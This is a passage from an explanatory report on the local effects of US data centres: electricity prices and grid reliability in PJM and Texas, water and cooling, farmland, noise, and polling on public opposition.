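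Elsewhere, people may well be blaming data centres for price increases that have other causes. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that average US electricity prices had risen by almost 29 per cent since 2019, before adjusting for inflation. It cites data centres as a reason for major grid investment, but it also mentions gas exports, wars, and the rising cost of wind and solar power. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* adds the replacement of old equipment and the cost of storms and wildfires. Between 2021 and 2024, the average rate roughly kept pace with inflation.

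### What Texas could pay by 2030

Texas has its own grid and wholesale electricity market. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if all 371 data centre projects announced there, totalling 38.9 GW, were running by 2030. With 2023 weather, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh between May and October, or about $87 over the six months for a household with average US consumption. With the weather of other recent years, the increase would range from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

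About two-thirds of the 1.64-cent increase came from higher wholesale prices and a third from transmission lines. Making data centres pay for their own connections would therefore leave most of the increase. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centres had a larger effect, reducing the increase to 0.92 cents.

Developers will surely not build everything they have announced, but building less would not reduce the effect on wholesale prices proportionally. When Zhou and colleagues included only a quarter of the demand, the increase in wholesale prices was still about 60 per cent as large.

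*AI for AI* (2026), which also models Texas, finds that the average wholesale price would roughly double within a decade if demand grew as fast as the grid operator expects and nobody built new supply. Companies would build some, but in the model investors gradually stop building even while data centres keep arriving, because each new plant lowers the price that their existing plants earn. A newcomer with no plants would not have this reason to stop, so the result probably depends on how much of the market a few large owners control.

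### What would protect other customers?

A state regulator can approve a special tariff, or price schedule, for very large users. The tariff can require a data centre to pay for its own connection and to make minimum payments for years, whether or not it uses the power. In the illustration above, a guaranteed $250 million a year would protect other customers even if the data centre never opened. Both these tariffs and individual contracts, such as the partly blacked-out one for Saline Township, are binding once the regulator approves them. Florida has gone further, with a law against shifting data centres' costs onto ordinary customers.

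State rules have a serious gap in PJM, because they do not control the regional capacity price. A data centre in Virginia can pay for every wire and substation it needs and still raise the price of capacity for a family in New Jersey.

Data centres could also supply their own power. In January 2026, PJM's board decided to offer a faster connection to large users that bring new generation, but it kept the arrangement voluntary. A site that never connects to the grid, like the one near Jessica Medeiros's home in Virginia, should have little effect on capacity prices. It may still compete for gas and turbines, and it exposes its neighbours to exhaust.

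The special purchase that PJM planned after July's auction is meant to shift more of the cost to large users. Under the amended plan, filed on 29 October (PJM, 2026), the purchase would start on 1 March 2027. PJM would buy capacity for up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt per day, about 70 per cent above July's cap. It would bill the companies that supply electricity to customers, based on how fast demand from large users was growing in each area. Those companies could still pass the cost on to households. In its original filing, PJM acknowledged that success depended on states protecting retail customers (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

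FERC, the federal energy regulator, was not satisfied with that version. PJM says FERC "largely accepted" it in September. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) describes the approval as partial and says FERC was concerned about how PJM would divide the costs. The charges would be binding if FERC approved the new version.

The Trump administration's main answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed on 4 March 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agreed to build, bring or buy new generation and to pay for all the infrastructure that delivers their power. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity. In the White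 House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, described it as a pledge that new data centres would not raise residential prices.

The pledge's terms would deal with most of the problems in this section, but it is voluntary, as TechInformed notes. A customer whose bill goes up can't enforce it. It also covers only the companies that signed, which do not include CoreWeave, which is building in Kenilworth, New Jersey. A signatory could make parts of the pledge binding by putting the same terms into a utility contract or tariff.

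Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that even sincere companies could not keep the pledge in PJM under the current rules, because their demand goes into the same auction as everyone else's and raises the price for everyone. He wants data centres to contract for their own generation, and PJM to hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Under this plan, other customers would not pay for capacity for forecast data centres that never appeared. His proposal addresses the costs in the auction table most directly, but PJM has not adopted it.

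### Could households lose power?

Tucker Carlson's complaint about going without electricity because machines need it is about supply as well as price. PJM aims to have enough capacity to run short only once in ten years. July's auction left it 6,831 MW below that standard, and the previous auction left it about 6,500 MW below. These were the first PJM auctions in which the region as a whole fell short.

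PJM describes the shortfall as a greater level of risk, which does not mean that blackouts are coming. It still expects a reserve of 14.7 per cent above forecast peak demand in 2028–29, but it had calculated that it needed 20 per cent to meet its standard for 2027–28.

The consultancy Synapse Energy Economics led a more alarming study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In its worst case, PJM would fail to meet demand on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times as often as its planning standard allows, as DiGangi reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (2026). On such days, a grid operator normally cuts off some customers in turn to keep the whole network from failing. The worst case is useful for planning but is not a forecast. The study appeared in September, before the analysts' much smaller estimate of the capacity PJM would need to buy,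 and the danger will be smaller if fewer data centres arrive by 2028.

Grid rules partly determine who loses power first in a shortage. PJM has proposed that new large users either bring their own capacity, have PJM buy it for them through the special purchase, or accept that PJM may cut their supply when the region runs short. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* reports that PJM filed the rules for such cuts with FERC on 13 August. If the rules take effect, PJM would reduce supply to those data centres before it had to disconnect homes. The companies that signed the White House pledge also promised to make their backup generators available in emergencies, but the pledge is voluntary. FERC is also working on mandatory standards, and in July it set deadlines for rules on data centres and grid reliability, according to Howland's *PJM capacity auction results compound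 ‘alarm bells’* (2026).

The location of new demand matters as much as its total size. Zhou and colleagues modelled the same 5 GW of new demand at different points on the Texas grid, without adding any lines or plants. The grid failed to deliver 34.5 gigawatt-hours over a season when the demand was near Houston, and 18,700 gigawatt-hours when it was at Childress, a small town in the north of the state. Some of the rural areas that developers now favour have cheap land but too few lines to bring in the electricity. New transmission lines solved the problem at every site in the model. So did gas plants next to the data centres, though neighbours could object to those too.

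## Do data centres take water and farmland that communities need?

Some data centres use as much water as a town. Most use far less, and all of them together use very little compared with American farming. The communities at risk are those with a small water system or a shrinking water source, and developers are planning some very large projects in such places. Data centres will cover only a tiny share of the country's farmland, though one campus can permanently change a township.

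### How water cools a data centre

Cooling has two stages. Air or liquid first carries heat away from the chips, and other equipment then moves that heat out of the building. The second stage uses most of the water.

In evaporative cooling, warm water runs through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and takes heat with it. The minerals stay behind, so the remaining water gets saltier. After four or five cycles, operators "dump the water, and it goes down the sewer", Robert Mace of Texas State University told The Austin Chronicle.

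Closed-loop cooling circulates the same water or other fluid through sealed pipes, but the fluid has to lose its heat before it returns to the chips. Fans can cool it by blowing outdoor air across the pipes, as in a car radiator, which evaporates no water. A cooling tower can also cool it, but evaporates a lot of water. So a developer can truthfully promise a closed loop around the chips and still need a great deal of water.

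The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and Oracle are building, shows how much water use depends on the second stage of cooling. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), the site's closed loop needs 8 million gallons of city water for the first fill, plus an unknown amount for topping up. The city uses 22 million gallons a day. *Thirsty for Data* (Kinney and Cook, 2026), a presentation for the nonprofit Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), estimates how much water a 1.2 GW site there would use with the same kind of loop but different outdoor equipment. Water-cooled chillers would need 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons a year, or 13 to 21 million a day. Chillers that use both water and air would need 0.6 to 1.3 billion a year. The Austin Chronicle describes the actual design as non-evaporative, which should avoid most of this water use.

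Margaret Cook of HARC told the Chronicle she doubted that claim, because water that keeps absorbing heat can't go on cooling anything. She is right that the heat has to go somewhere, but fans and chillers can release it into the air without using up the water. Doing so takes electricity.

*Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a paper from COMPASS, a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin, gives typical ranges for each method. The table applies them to a site whose computers draw 100 MW around the clock.

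| Cooling method | Water used per day | Power for the whole site | Equipment cost (cooling towers = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 1.1–1.6 million gallons | 130–135 MW | 1 |
| Towers with heat pumps | 310,000–960,000 gallons | 115–125 MW | 3 |
| Heat pumps | 190,000–310,000 gallons | 120–140 MW | 5 |
| Dry cooling (outdoor air) | 0–24,000 gallons | 140–180 MW | 0.5 |

Dry cooling is cheap to build but expensive to run, and it works badly in hot climates. Heat pumps save most of the water without much extra power, but they cost five times as much as cooling towers. Where water is cheap and unrestricted, a company trying to keep costs down will often choose evaporative cooling.

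Liquid that touches or passes close to the chips removes heat more efficiently than air does. A later version of COMPASS's paper explains that this lets operators use less efficient equipment outdoors. Several operators already do without cooling towers. Google has committed to air-cooled, closed-loop systems at its new data centres, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### Withdrawn, consumed, and used at the power plant

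Data centres' reported water use can refer to either water withdrawn or water consumed, so two sites that report the same number of gallons may not be comparable. Water withdrawn is everything a site takes from a river, well or city main. Water consumed is the part that isn't returned, mostly because it evaporates. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, found that a typical data centre consumes 74 per cent of what it withdraws. The rest usually leaves as salty wastewater, which a sewage works has to handle.

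The power plants that supply data centres use water too. Gas, coal and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines and usually need more for cooling, while wind and solar need hardly any. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres used 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and another 211 billion through their electricity, according to *Tech companies rarely reveal exactly how much water their data centers use*. The laboratory thought direct use could double or quadruple by 2028.

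ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) points out that the 211 billion gallons includes evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Those reservoirs would lose nearly all of that water whether or not a data centre bought the power. State estimates give a much lower ratio of water used at power plants to water used for cooling. *Thirsty Data* (Cook and Kinney, 2026), a presentation to New Mexico's legislators, estimates that data centres there use about 152 million gallons a year for cooling and 350 million at power plants. That is a little over two to one, compared with twelve to one nationally.

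The ratio affects how much water a company saves overall by switching to dry cooling. In the table above, the switch saves at least 1.1 million gallons a day on site and adds between 5 and 50 MW of electricity demand. At New Mexico's rate of about 0.22 gallons per kilowatt-hour, power plants would use 26,000 to 260,000 gallons a day to meet that demand, so the switch still saves a lot of water. At the national rate of more than a gallon per kilowatt-hour, supplying 50 MW would use about 1.3 million gallons a day, which could cancel the saving.

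Even then, the town beside the data centre might be better off. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) notes that the power plants that respond to a data centre's electricity demand can be in a different river basin. Dry cooling may therefore move water use from a town with a failing well to a plant on a large river, but it may also move water use to a place where water is scarcer.

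### Was the 49 billion gallons in Texas ever measured?

Campaigners and reporters often repeat that data centres in Texas used 49 billion gallons of water in 2025 and could use 399 billion by 2030. Both figures are modelled estimates from HARC. The Austin Chronicle published them in the summer of 2025, before HARC had released the paper behind them. The Next Web attributed the 2030 projection to a university, but HARC is not a university.

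HARC's *Texas Data Center Boom Could Consume Up to 161 Billion Gallons* (2026), released in January, gives much lower estimates than the earlier figures, which it doesn't mention. It puts water use at 25 billion gallons a year, including water for electricity, and at 29 to 161 billion by 2030. In March, Kinney and Cook's slides still showed 49 billion for 2025 (34 billion for cooling and 15 billion at power plants) beside the new range for 2030. At the low end of that range, water use would fall by about 40 per cent during a building boom.

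The 34 billion gallons also conflicts with the same slides' average of 95 gallons of cooling water per megawatt-hour. At that rate, Texas data centres would have to draw about 41 GW on average to use that much water. *Thirsty Data* (Cook, 2026), a blog post that accompanied the January paper, puts their demand at a little over 9.5 GW.

A change in the assumed cooling rate probably explains most of the revision. Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, quoted an earlier HARC average of 793 gallons per megawatt-hour, about eight times the later figure of 95. At that later rate, 9.5 GW of demand would need about 8 billion gallons a year for cooling. Adding the 15 billion used at power plants gives 23 billion, close to the published total. Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026) also reports that data centres directly used 8 billion gallons in 2024. Gas, coal and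 nuclear plants in Texas consumed 116 billion gallons that year to supply all their customers.

So the better figure is 25 billion gallons, or about 0.4 per cent of the state's water use, but it is also an estimate. Nobody has measured the total, partly because the industry withholds much of the data. State law requires data centres to answer an annual water survey, with a maximum fine of $500 for failing to do so, but The Texas Tribune reported that only 17 per cent of those surveyed in 2025 responded.

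The projection for 2030 is so wide because it depends on how many data centres open. Cook used two forecasts from the operator of the Texas grid, which first estimated that data centres would need 77,965 MW by 2030 and later cut this to 22,175 MW.

### How unusual is 5 million gallons a day?

Messersmith-Glavin and COMPASS both quote another common figure, that the largest data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. At that rate, a data centre would use 1.8 billion gallons a year, or about 5,600 acre-feet. (An acre-foot, the unit western farmers use, covers an acre to a depth of one foot and is about 326,000 gallons.) A water-intensive crop in a dry region may need 3 acre-feet per acre each year, so the same water could irrigate about 1,900 acres, more than three times the area of the Saline Township site.

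Very few data centres can be using 5 million gallons of water a day. The Pacific Institute found withdrawals ranging from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day. Ten sites using 5 million gallons a day would have exceeded Lawrence Berkeley's estimate for all US data centres in 2023. That estimate averages roughly 11,000 gallons a day for each of the country's approximately 4,100 data centres, so even the 300,000 gallons a day that The Austin Chronicle gives for an average mid-sized data centre looks too high to be typical.

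This average includes many small, old buildings, so it is a poor guide to the campuses now under construction. On COMPASS's figures, a site with cooling towers would use 5 million gallons of water a day once its computers drew between 320 and 450 MW. Several planned campuses would draw much more power than that. Whether such high water use stays rare will depend mainly on how many of them use evaporative cooling.

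### Small beside farming, large beside a small town

People who think the worry is exaggerated usually compare data centres with farms. At 3 acre-feet an acre, the 17 billion gallons that US data centres used directly in 2023 would have irrigated about 17,000 acres, while American farmers irrigate more than 50 million. Counting all the water used for their electricity, including reservoirs, raises the figure to about 230,000 acres, which is less than half of one per cent of the irrigated total. The Next Web reports that a proposed data centre in California's Imperial County, where about 50 people protested in July, would take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River. At the same rate, that water would irrigate fewer than 300 acres.

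This answers the claim that data centres are draining the country well, but it doesn't help a town that is short of water, because water is expensive to move and a surplus in Iowa is no use to west Texas. Yi Ding of Purdue University made this point to The Texas Tribune, which also described residents of Amarillo organising against five planned data centres. Amarillo depends mainly on the Ogallala Aquifer, which people already pump faster than rain refills it. A new user there makes wells run dry sooner, even if it uses only a small share of the nation's water.

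*Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) compared the locations of 4,147 US data centres with local water conditions. Nearly three-quarters face at least one month of water stress a year, about 30 per cent face at least one month of extreme stress, and 12 per cent face stress all year. The study doesn't show that the data centres caused the stress, and a site with dry cooling adds little to it, but many companies have built where water is sometimes scarce. For this reason, *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which models 472 of the largest sites, warns against planning from national or state totals.

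Annual totals also don't show how much water data centres use on hot days. A water utility needs treatment plants, pumps and pipes large enough for its busiest day, and a data centre with evaporative cooling uses the most water on the same summer afternoons as everyone else. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates that US data centres could need between 697 million and 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. Data centres' direct water use in 2023 averaged about 47 million gallons a day.

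Those capacity figures are for peak demand, so they don't mean that data centres will use as much water as New York every day. But somebody has to pay for pipes that are half empty most of the year, and a small town may have no spare capacity. The study proposes that developers pay for enough new capacity or water savings to leave the community with as much as it had before. If the town refuses to supply the water, the data centre may use dry cooling instead, which needs more power on the hottest afternoons, when electricity is also scarce.

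Texas's state water plan projects demand from past use, so a new industry hardly appears in it until years after the buildings open. E&E News' *Texas water plan ignores data center surge* quotes an aquifer campaigner who complains that the plan leaves data centres out altogether. Cook told The Austin Chronicle that towns which accept them are "using up the water that was allocated to their population for the future". She suggested charging very large users a higher rate for each extra block of water, which would either discourage them from using the public supply or raise a good deal of money for the town.

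### Project Jupiter, New Mexico

Project Jupiter has most of the conditions for a serious local water dispute. The $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI is under construction at Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, near the Mexican border. Cook and Kinney list it at 2.45 GW. New Mexico has been in drought for years. Weissert and Montoya Bryan reported in August that long stretches of the Rio Grande in the middle of the state had dried up and that the state's largest reservoir was 1.3 per cent full, a level not seen since the early 1970s. A recent legal settlement also requires the state to send more water to Texas.

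Oracle says the finished complex will use little water because it will have closed-loop cooling and generate its power with fuel cells. It has pledged $50 million for local water and wastewater systems. It also plans to put sensors on farms to help growers irrigate more efficiently, which it expects to save 21 million gallons a year.

Project Jupiter's water use depends heavily on how it is cooled. If it ran at 80 per cent of capacity and used water at the average rate in Cook and Kinney's slides, it would need about 1.6 billion gallons a year, enough for nearly 1,700 acres of crops. A dry-cooled site would need a small fraction of that. In the same slides, all of New Mexico's current data centres account for 0.05 per cent of the state's water use, and all those planned would account for 1 to 2.4 per cent, depending on how quickly the state replaces its older power plants. These projections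 assume average cooling, so they overstate Project Jupiter's share if Oracle's claim about cooling is right.

The court case was about water for construction, which Oracle's claim doesn't cover. In October 2025 the state engineer, who controls water rights in New Mexico, gave Santa Teresa Capital emergency permission to drill a replacement well for the building site. On 20 August 2026 the conservation group that opposed the well went to the state's supreme court. Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026) argued that the engineer should have told the public and held a hearing first. It reported that the well had supplied more than 103 million gallons since April.

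That is about 320 acre-feet, enough to irrigate a little over 100 acres for a year. It isn't much for a county full of pecan orchards, but it is nearly five times what Oracle's sensors are supposed to save annually, and the well pumped it in less than five months during a severe drought.

Three days later, on a Sunday night, the court ordered a temporary halt. Water use at the site had to stop immediately, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026). Willis (2026) reported in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization* that the court also halted the state's work on an air-quality permit for the complex.

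The brief victory ended on 17 September, when the court unanimously rejected challenges from two environmental groups, according to KUNM's *FRI* (2026), and lifted the stay on the air permit, according to Salas (2026) in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*. The following week, Kinsey (2026) confirmed in *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* that the site could use groundwater again.

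Because of the stay, the builders went without water from the well for a few weeks. The petition was about the procedure the engineer should have followed, so the end of the stay doesn't settle whether the valley can spare the water. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, the water lawyer standing for the county commission, raised a broader fear, telling Weissert and Montoya Bryan that if farmers had to compete for the last of the water, "those big companies are going to win". Oracle could address much of that fear by publishing the complex's actual water use every month once it opens.

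### Discoloured tap water in Richland Parish, Louisiana

The Next Web reported in July that residents near Meta's site in Richland Parish had complained of rust-coloured tap water and switched to bottled water. The article presents this as part of the case against data centres, but it gives no test results and doesn't state when the problem began or whether the homes share a water supply with the site.

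Meta's data centre could be linked to the rust-coloured water. Such water usually contains iron, either from the ground or from old pipes. A large new user can change the speed or direction of flow in a main and stir up years of sediment, and heavy pumping can change what nearby wells draw in. An ageing rural system can also produce brown water on its own. Identifying the cause would require comparing complaints and water tests from before and after construction began, and checking them against records of flushing, repairs and pumping.

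Without that evidence, the complaints give the parish and Meta good reason to test the water and publish the results, but they do little to show that a data centre elsewhere would turn a town's water brown.

### How much farmland is at stake?

There seems to be no reliable national count of the farmland lost to data centres. Pew counted more than 1,500 data centres in development. If each took 575 acres of farmland, as the Saline Township project did, the total would be about 860,000 acres, or around 0.1 per cent of the roughly 880 million acres of farmland in the United States. The true total is probably much lower. A few campuses are larger than Saline's, but most planned data centres are smaller, some are in cities, and developers will abandon many of them.

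Judy Stroy's fear for the food supply is therefore hard to support at a national level, but her worry about the land around her village is much more reasonable. Developers have offered $40,000 an acre, four times the usual local price. A neighbour who wants to expand a corn and soybean farm can't match that, because the crops would never earn it back. As more owners sell, the local co-operative has fewer farmers to buy from and supply, and land that has been built on is seldom farmed again.

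High land prices do little to steer developers towards poorer soil. Project Blue in Arizona was a $3.6 billion plan on 290 acres. At $40,000 an acre, the land would have cost $11.6 million, about 0.3 per cent of the budget. A developer can pay four times the going rate for prime farmland with little effect on its total costs, so a county that wants to protect its best soil will have to use zoning.

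A data centre's water use can also take farmland outside its site out of production. If the data centre in the example above got its 5 million gallons a day from irrigators, 1,900 acres could lose their irrigation. With dry cooling, the farmland lost would be close to the area of the site.

### Noise

Dry cooling is noisy for neighbours because it depends on large fans. The Texas Tribune calls the fans in air-cooled data centres "notoriously loud". Backup generators and on-site gas turbines add to the noise. In Michigan, a campaigner told Messersmith-Glavin that people objected to "humming noises" as well as to utility costs and water use. A spokesperson for the Tonawanda Seneca Nation feared that noise from the data centre proposed beside its territory would drive away nearby animals.

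Noise from a data centre depends on the equipment, the distance and what lies in between, so complaints about one site don't reliably predict the noise at another. Mason County's limit of 50 decibels, about the level of a quiet conversation, gives residents a standard they can measure and enforce. A county that requires dry cooling to protect its wells has more reason than most to set a noise limit.

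## How much of the opposition comes from distrust of politics and Big Tech?

Distrust seems to explain why people reject developers' promises better than it explains why they object to data centres in the first place. Asked for their reasons, opponents mostly cite water, power, bills and effects on their local area. But many still object when a pollster describes a data centre that would use no water and add nothing to anyone's bill. No survey seems to have measured how much of the opposition comes from distrust, partly because pollsters seldom list it as a possible reason.

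### Four explanations and what they predict

In *What's in It for Me?*, Sagatelova and Becker (2026) of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, attribute the opposition less to feelings about AI than to "anger and distrust of large corporations and government". Third Way held an online focus group of 100 swing voters in June, in which one participant complained that "we end up paying for their corporate welfare".

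Other opponents say they are defending their homes. Elena Schlossberg, who organises opponents in Prince William County, Virginia, described the dispute to Fortune (2025) as "people who live here versus people who want to industrialize where we live" and said it had never been between Republicans and Democrats.

Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which counts blocked and delayed projects, thinks many opponents see stopping data centres as a way to stop AI. "What they oppose is AI," he told Bove (2026) in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Neuman that people fear AI will take their jobs or even wipe out humanity, and that they feel they have lost control of the technology.

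The last explanation is the cost of living. Dana Fisher of American University told Grist (2026) that the Iran war had pushed up prices and made people "super aware" of anything else that might make energy more expensive. Fisher thought this worked well "across ideological lines".

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Distrust | People still object after a company promises to pay its own costs, and binding rules reassure them more than promises do |
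| Home and property | Opposition falls with distance, and compensation wins people over |
| Fear of AI | Opposition follows people's views of AI and spares data centres with other uses |
| Cost of living | People who worry about bills object most, and protection from higher bills wins many of them over |

Most people probably have several of these motives at once. When the National Security Institute asked about five possible influences on people's views, close to 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said that all five had mattered. The five, which did not include trust, were quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI.

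### The reasons people give

Gallup asked opponents in April 2026 to explain their views in their own words. Jones reported that half mentioned data centres' use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. The Washington Times (2026) lists 22 per cent for quality of life, 20 per cent for the cost of living, 16 per cent for pollution and 14 per cent for negative views of AI. Jones's summary does not mention distrust of companies or politicians.

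Bills come up far more often in other surveys. Bove reports that 67 per cent cited rising energy bills in a survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, an advisory firm. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59 per cent said higher energy or water prices would be on their minds, about twice as many as mentioned jobs. These figures are roughly three times Gallup's, presumably because it is easier to agree with a reason on a list than to think of it unprompted. An open question probably misses some reasons people hold, and a list probably picks up some they hold only weakly.

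Milltown also found that 59 per cent thought the gains from AI would go mainly to companies rather than people like them. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring distrust of Big Tech, but someone can expect a company to keep its profits without thinking it dishonest.

Republicans and Democrats give broadly similar reasons for opposing data centres. In the National Security Institute's survey, "water" and "power" were by far the most common words among opponents in both parties, but "environment" was much more common among Democrats. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) also found a larger partisan gap on the environment than on energy costs. Half of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, while 44 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans said they were mostly bad for home energy costs.

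### Distance and compensation

In Change Research's April poll, opposition to data centres was about 20 points higher near voters' own homes than nationally. Concern for property could explain that gap, but it can't explain much of the 39-point rise in national opposition after March 2025. That concern would have widened the gap, which instead narrowed from 26 points.

Bove's headline figure, that only 8 per cent of opponents live near a data centre, is weaker evidence against the property explanation than it seems, because it includes only people who said they knew for sure that there was one nearby. By Pew's count, 38 per cent of Americans live within five miles of one, so many have a data centre nearby without realising it. Bove also quotes a more useful finding from Pew, that living close to a data centre "doesn't have much of an effect" on people's opinion of them. But most existing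 sites are fairly ordinary buildings in cities, and living beside a gigawatt campus may well have a different effect.

Virginians also accepted data centres for years. In 2023, when the state already had a large cluster outside Washington, 69 per cent of its voters said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, according to The Spokesman-Review. Since then data centres have become almost as unwelcome there as nuclear power plants. The number of data centres, the price of electricity and the national argument about AI have all grown, so the change has no single obvious cause.

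The best evidence for the property explanation is a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, described in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, compared people's support for a local data centre with what they expected it to do to prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. The expected effect on quality of life mattered nearly three times as much to their support as any other. He concluded that people judge data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects.

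But "quality of life" is a very broad category. Somebody who dislikes AI or Meta may well say that a Meta data centre would make the town a worse place to live, and the survey would count that dislike as a concern about quality of life. Opinion has also moved since. Ansolabehere found data centres somewhat less popular than e-commerce warehouses. In August 2026, ITIF found that supporters of a local warehouse outnumbered opponents by 21 points, while opponents of a local data centre outnumbered supporters by 20. Warehouses are also big, plain buildings with lorry traffic, so neighbours' usual objections to large buildings can't account for all of that gap. Water and power use might account for some of it.

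ITIF also asked about nearby land that had no other viable use. Of the respondents, 49 per cent would leave it empty and 33 per cent would put a data centre on it. Those who would leave it empty can't be objecting to the loss of a farm or a better building.

Compensation has more effect than distance. The median price for supporting a local data centre was $10,000 per resident overall and $50,000 in households with incomes above $150,000. The National Security Institute calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is 2.4 per cent of the cost of a $10 billion campus, so some developers could afford it. The payments in the Saline Township settlement came to about $6,100 per resident, but none of the money went to residents directly.

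If opposition comes from concern about property, offering people money should reduce it, and for many people it apparently would. But the result is also consistent with distrust. A tax rebate is worth the same to a resident whether or not the developer keeps its promises about jobs and water, so accepting a rebate takes much less trust than believing those promises.

### Homeowners in Northern Virginia

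The activists whom Quart met in Loudoun County had mostly joined to protect their own homes, some of them in "exclusive private communities". Before she joined, Jessica Medeiros spent her free time running, walking her dog and seeing her boyfriend. She lives down the street from a gas-powered data centre, and her complaints are about the noise and soot from that one building. She might never have joined if its owner had put it ten miles away.

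In September, the county supervisors approved a 12-month pause that covers all of Loudoun, including places where none of these activists live. To get it, the activists had to work with people from the other party and learn how a county board operates.

These campaigners' beliefs may not have broadened as much as their campaign. Some refused to say anything against AI. Quart sees data centres as a product of "tech oligarchs", but that does not seem to be why they joined. Their involvement is decent evidence that concern about property can bring people into a cross-party campaign even if they did not already distrust Big Tech. Whether they stay involved after the pause ends will show more about how far their politics have changed.

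In neighbouring Prince William County, people fought a huge planned complex called the Digital Gateway. The American Prospect's *Take This Data Center and Shove It* (2026) compares the court case against it to convicting Al Capone of tax evasion, because opponents relied on a technicality. The left-leaning magazine describes Virginians as "weary of unrelenting economic chaos" and united against tech companies that were harming their communities. Schlossberg describes the fight more narrowly, as residents against people who want to industrialise the area. Both descriptions could be right about different members of the campaign.

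Data & Society's *Situating Virginia's Data Center Alley in a New Era of Tech Power* calls the local opposition a "big-tent coalition" and links the area's growth to its place at the centre of the US military industry. Homeowners there had years to watch data centres spread and get to know one another, whereas residents of a rural county facing its first proposal have to organise much faster, often with less money.

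### How much is about AI?

ITIF's pollsters asked whether the United States should build more data centres for various purposes, which is a good test of whether people object to AI or to data centres in general. The table compares the answers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage with those for training AI models.

| Group | Banking, streaming, photos (support / oppose) | Training AI (support / oppose) | Fall in net support |
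|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42% / 24% | 31% / 33% | 20 points |
| Planning to vote Democratic | 41% / 27% | 29% / 41% | 26 points |
| Planning to vote Republican | 54% / 19% | 46% / 24% | 13 points |
| Youngest adults | 41% / 25% | 31% / 38% | 23 points |

The buildings might look nearly identical from the outside, so much of the fall must come from views of AI. Some respondents, though, may have assumed that an AI data centre would use more power. The effect was twice as large among Democrats as among Republicans. Seb Wride of Public First, which ran the poll, said developers were "on the front-lines of an otherwise intangible argument" about how fast AI should advance.

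Mentioning AI made much less difference in Change Research's poll, but this doesn't necessarily contradict ITIF. By April 2026 many people probably thought of AI whenever they heard "data centre", so leaving out "AI" changed little. ITIF, however, gave people a specific and familiar alternative.

The evidence is weaker for local data centres. The wording made almost no difference to Change Research's local results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64 per cent of non-users and 60 per cent of heavy users. Views of AI also hardly changed while local opposition was rising.

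These polls suggest that views of AI affect support for building data centres nationally more than support for building one nearby. That would fit both Vila's description of opponents who live nowhere near a project and Quart's homeowners who have nothing against AI.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge "the AI industry at large" when they consider a data centre. Ansolabehere concluded almost the opposite a year earlier. Both conclusions may have been right at the time, because opinion changed quickly in between.

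People can also have a low opinion of the AI industry without fearing AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still think that the company behind it will break its promises to a small town. So the experiment supports distrust as an explanation at least as well as it supports fear of AI.

### Would people believe a promise?

Gallup found that people who worry about energy are only slightly more likely to oppose a local data centre than people who don't, which suggests that the cost of living is not the main cause of opposition. Among those worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73 per cent were opposed, compared with 65 per cent of those who were not worried. The gap between people who did and did not worry about the environment was 26 points.

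Worry about energy bills is also too common to distinguish supporters of data centres from opponents. In December 2025, 88 per cent of voters told Change Research they were at least somewhat concerned about the effect of data centres on energy prices, while 45 per cent supported building them nationally, so at least 33 per cent were both concerned about prices and in favour of building. In Ansolabehere's survey, people who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data centre than those who expected higher ones, but the gap roughly halved once he accounted for their other expectations.

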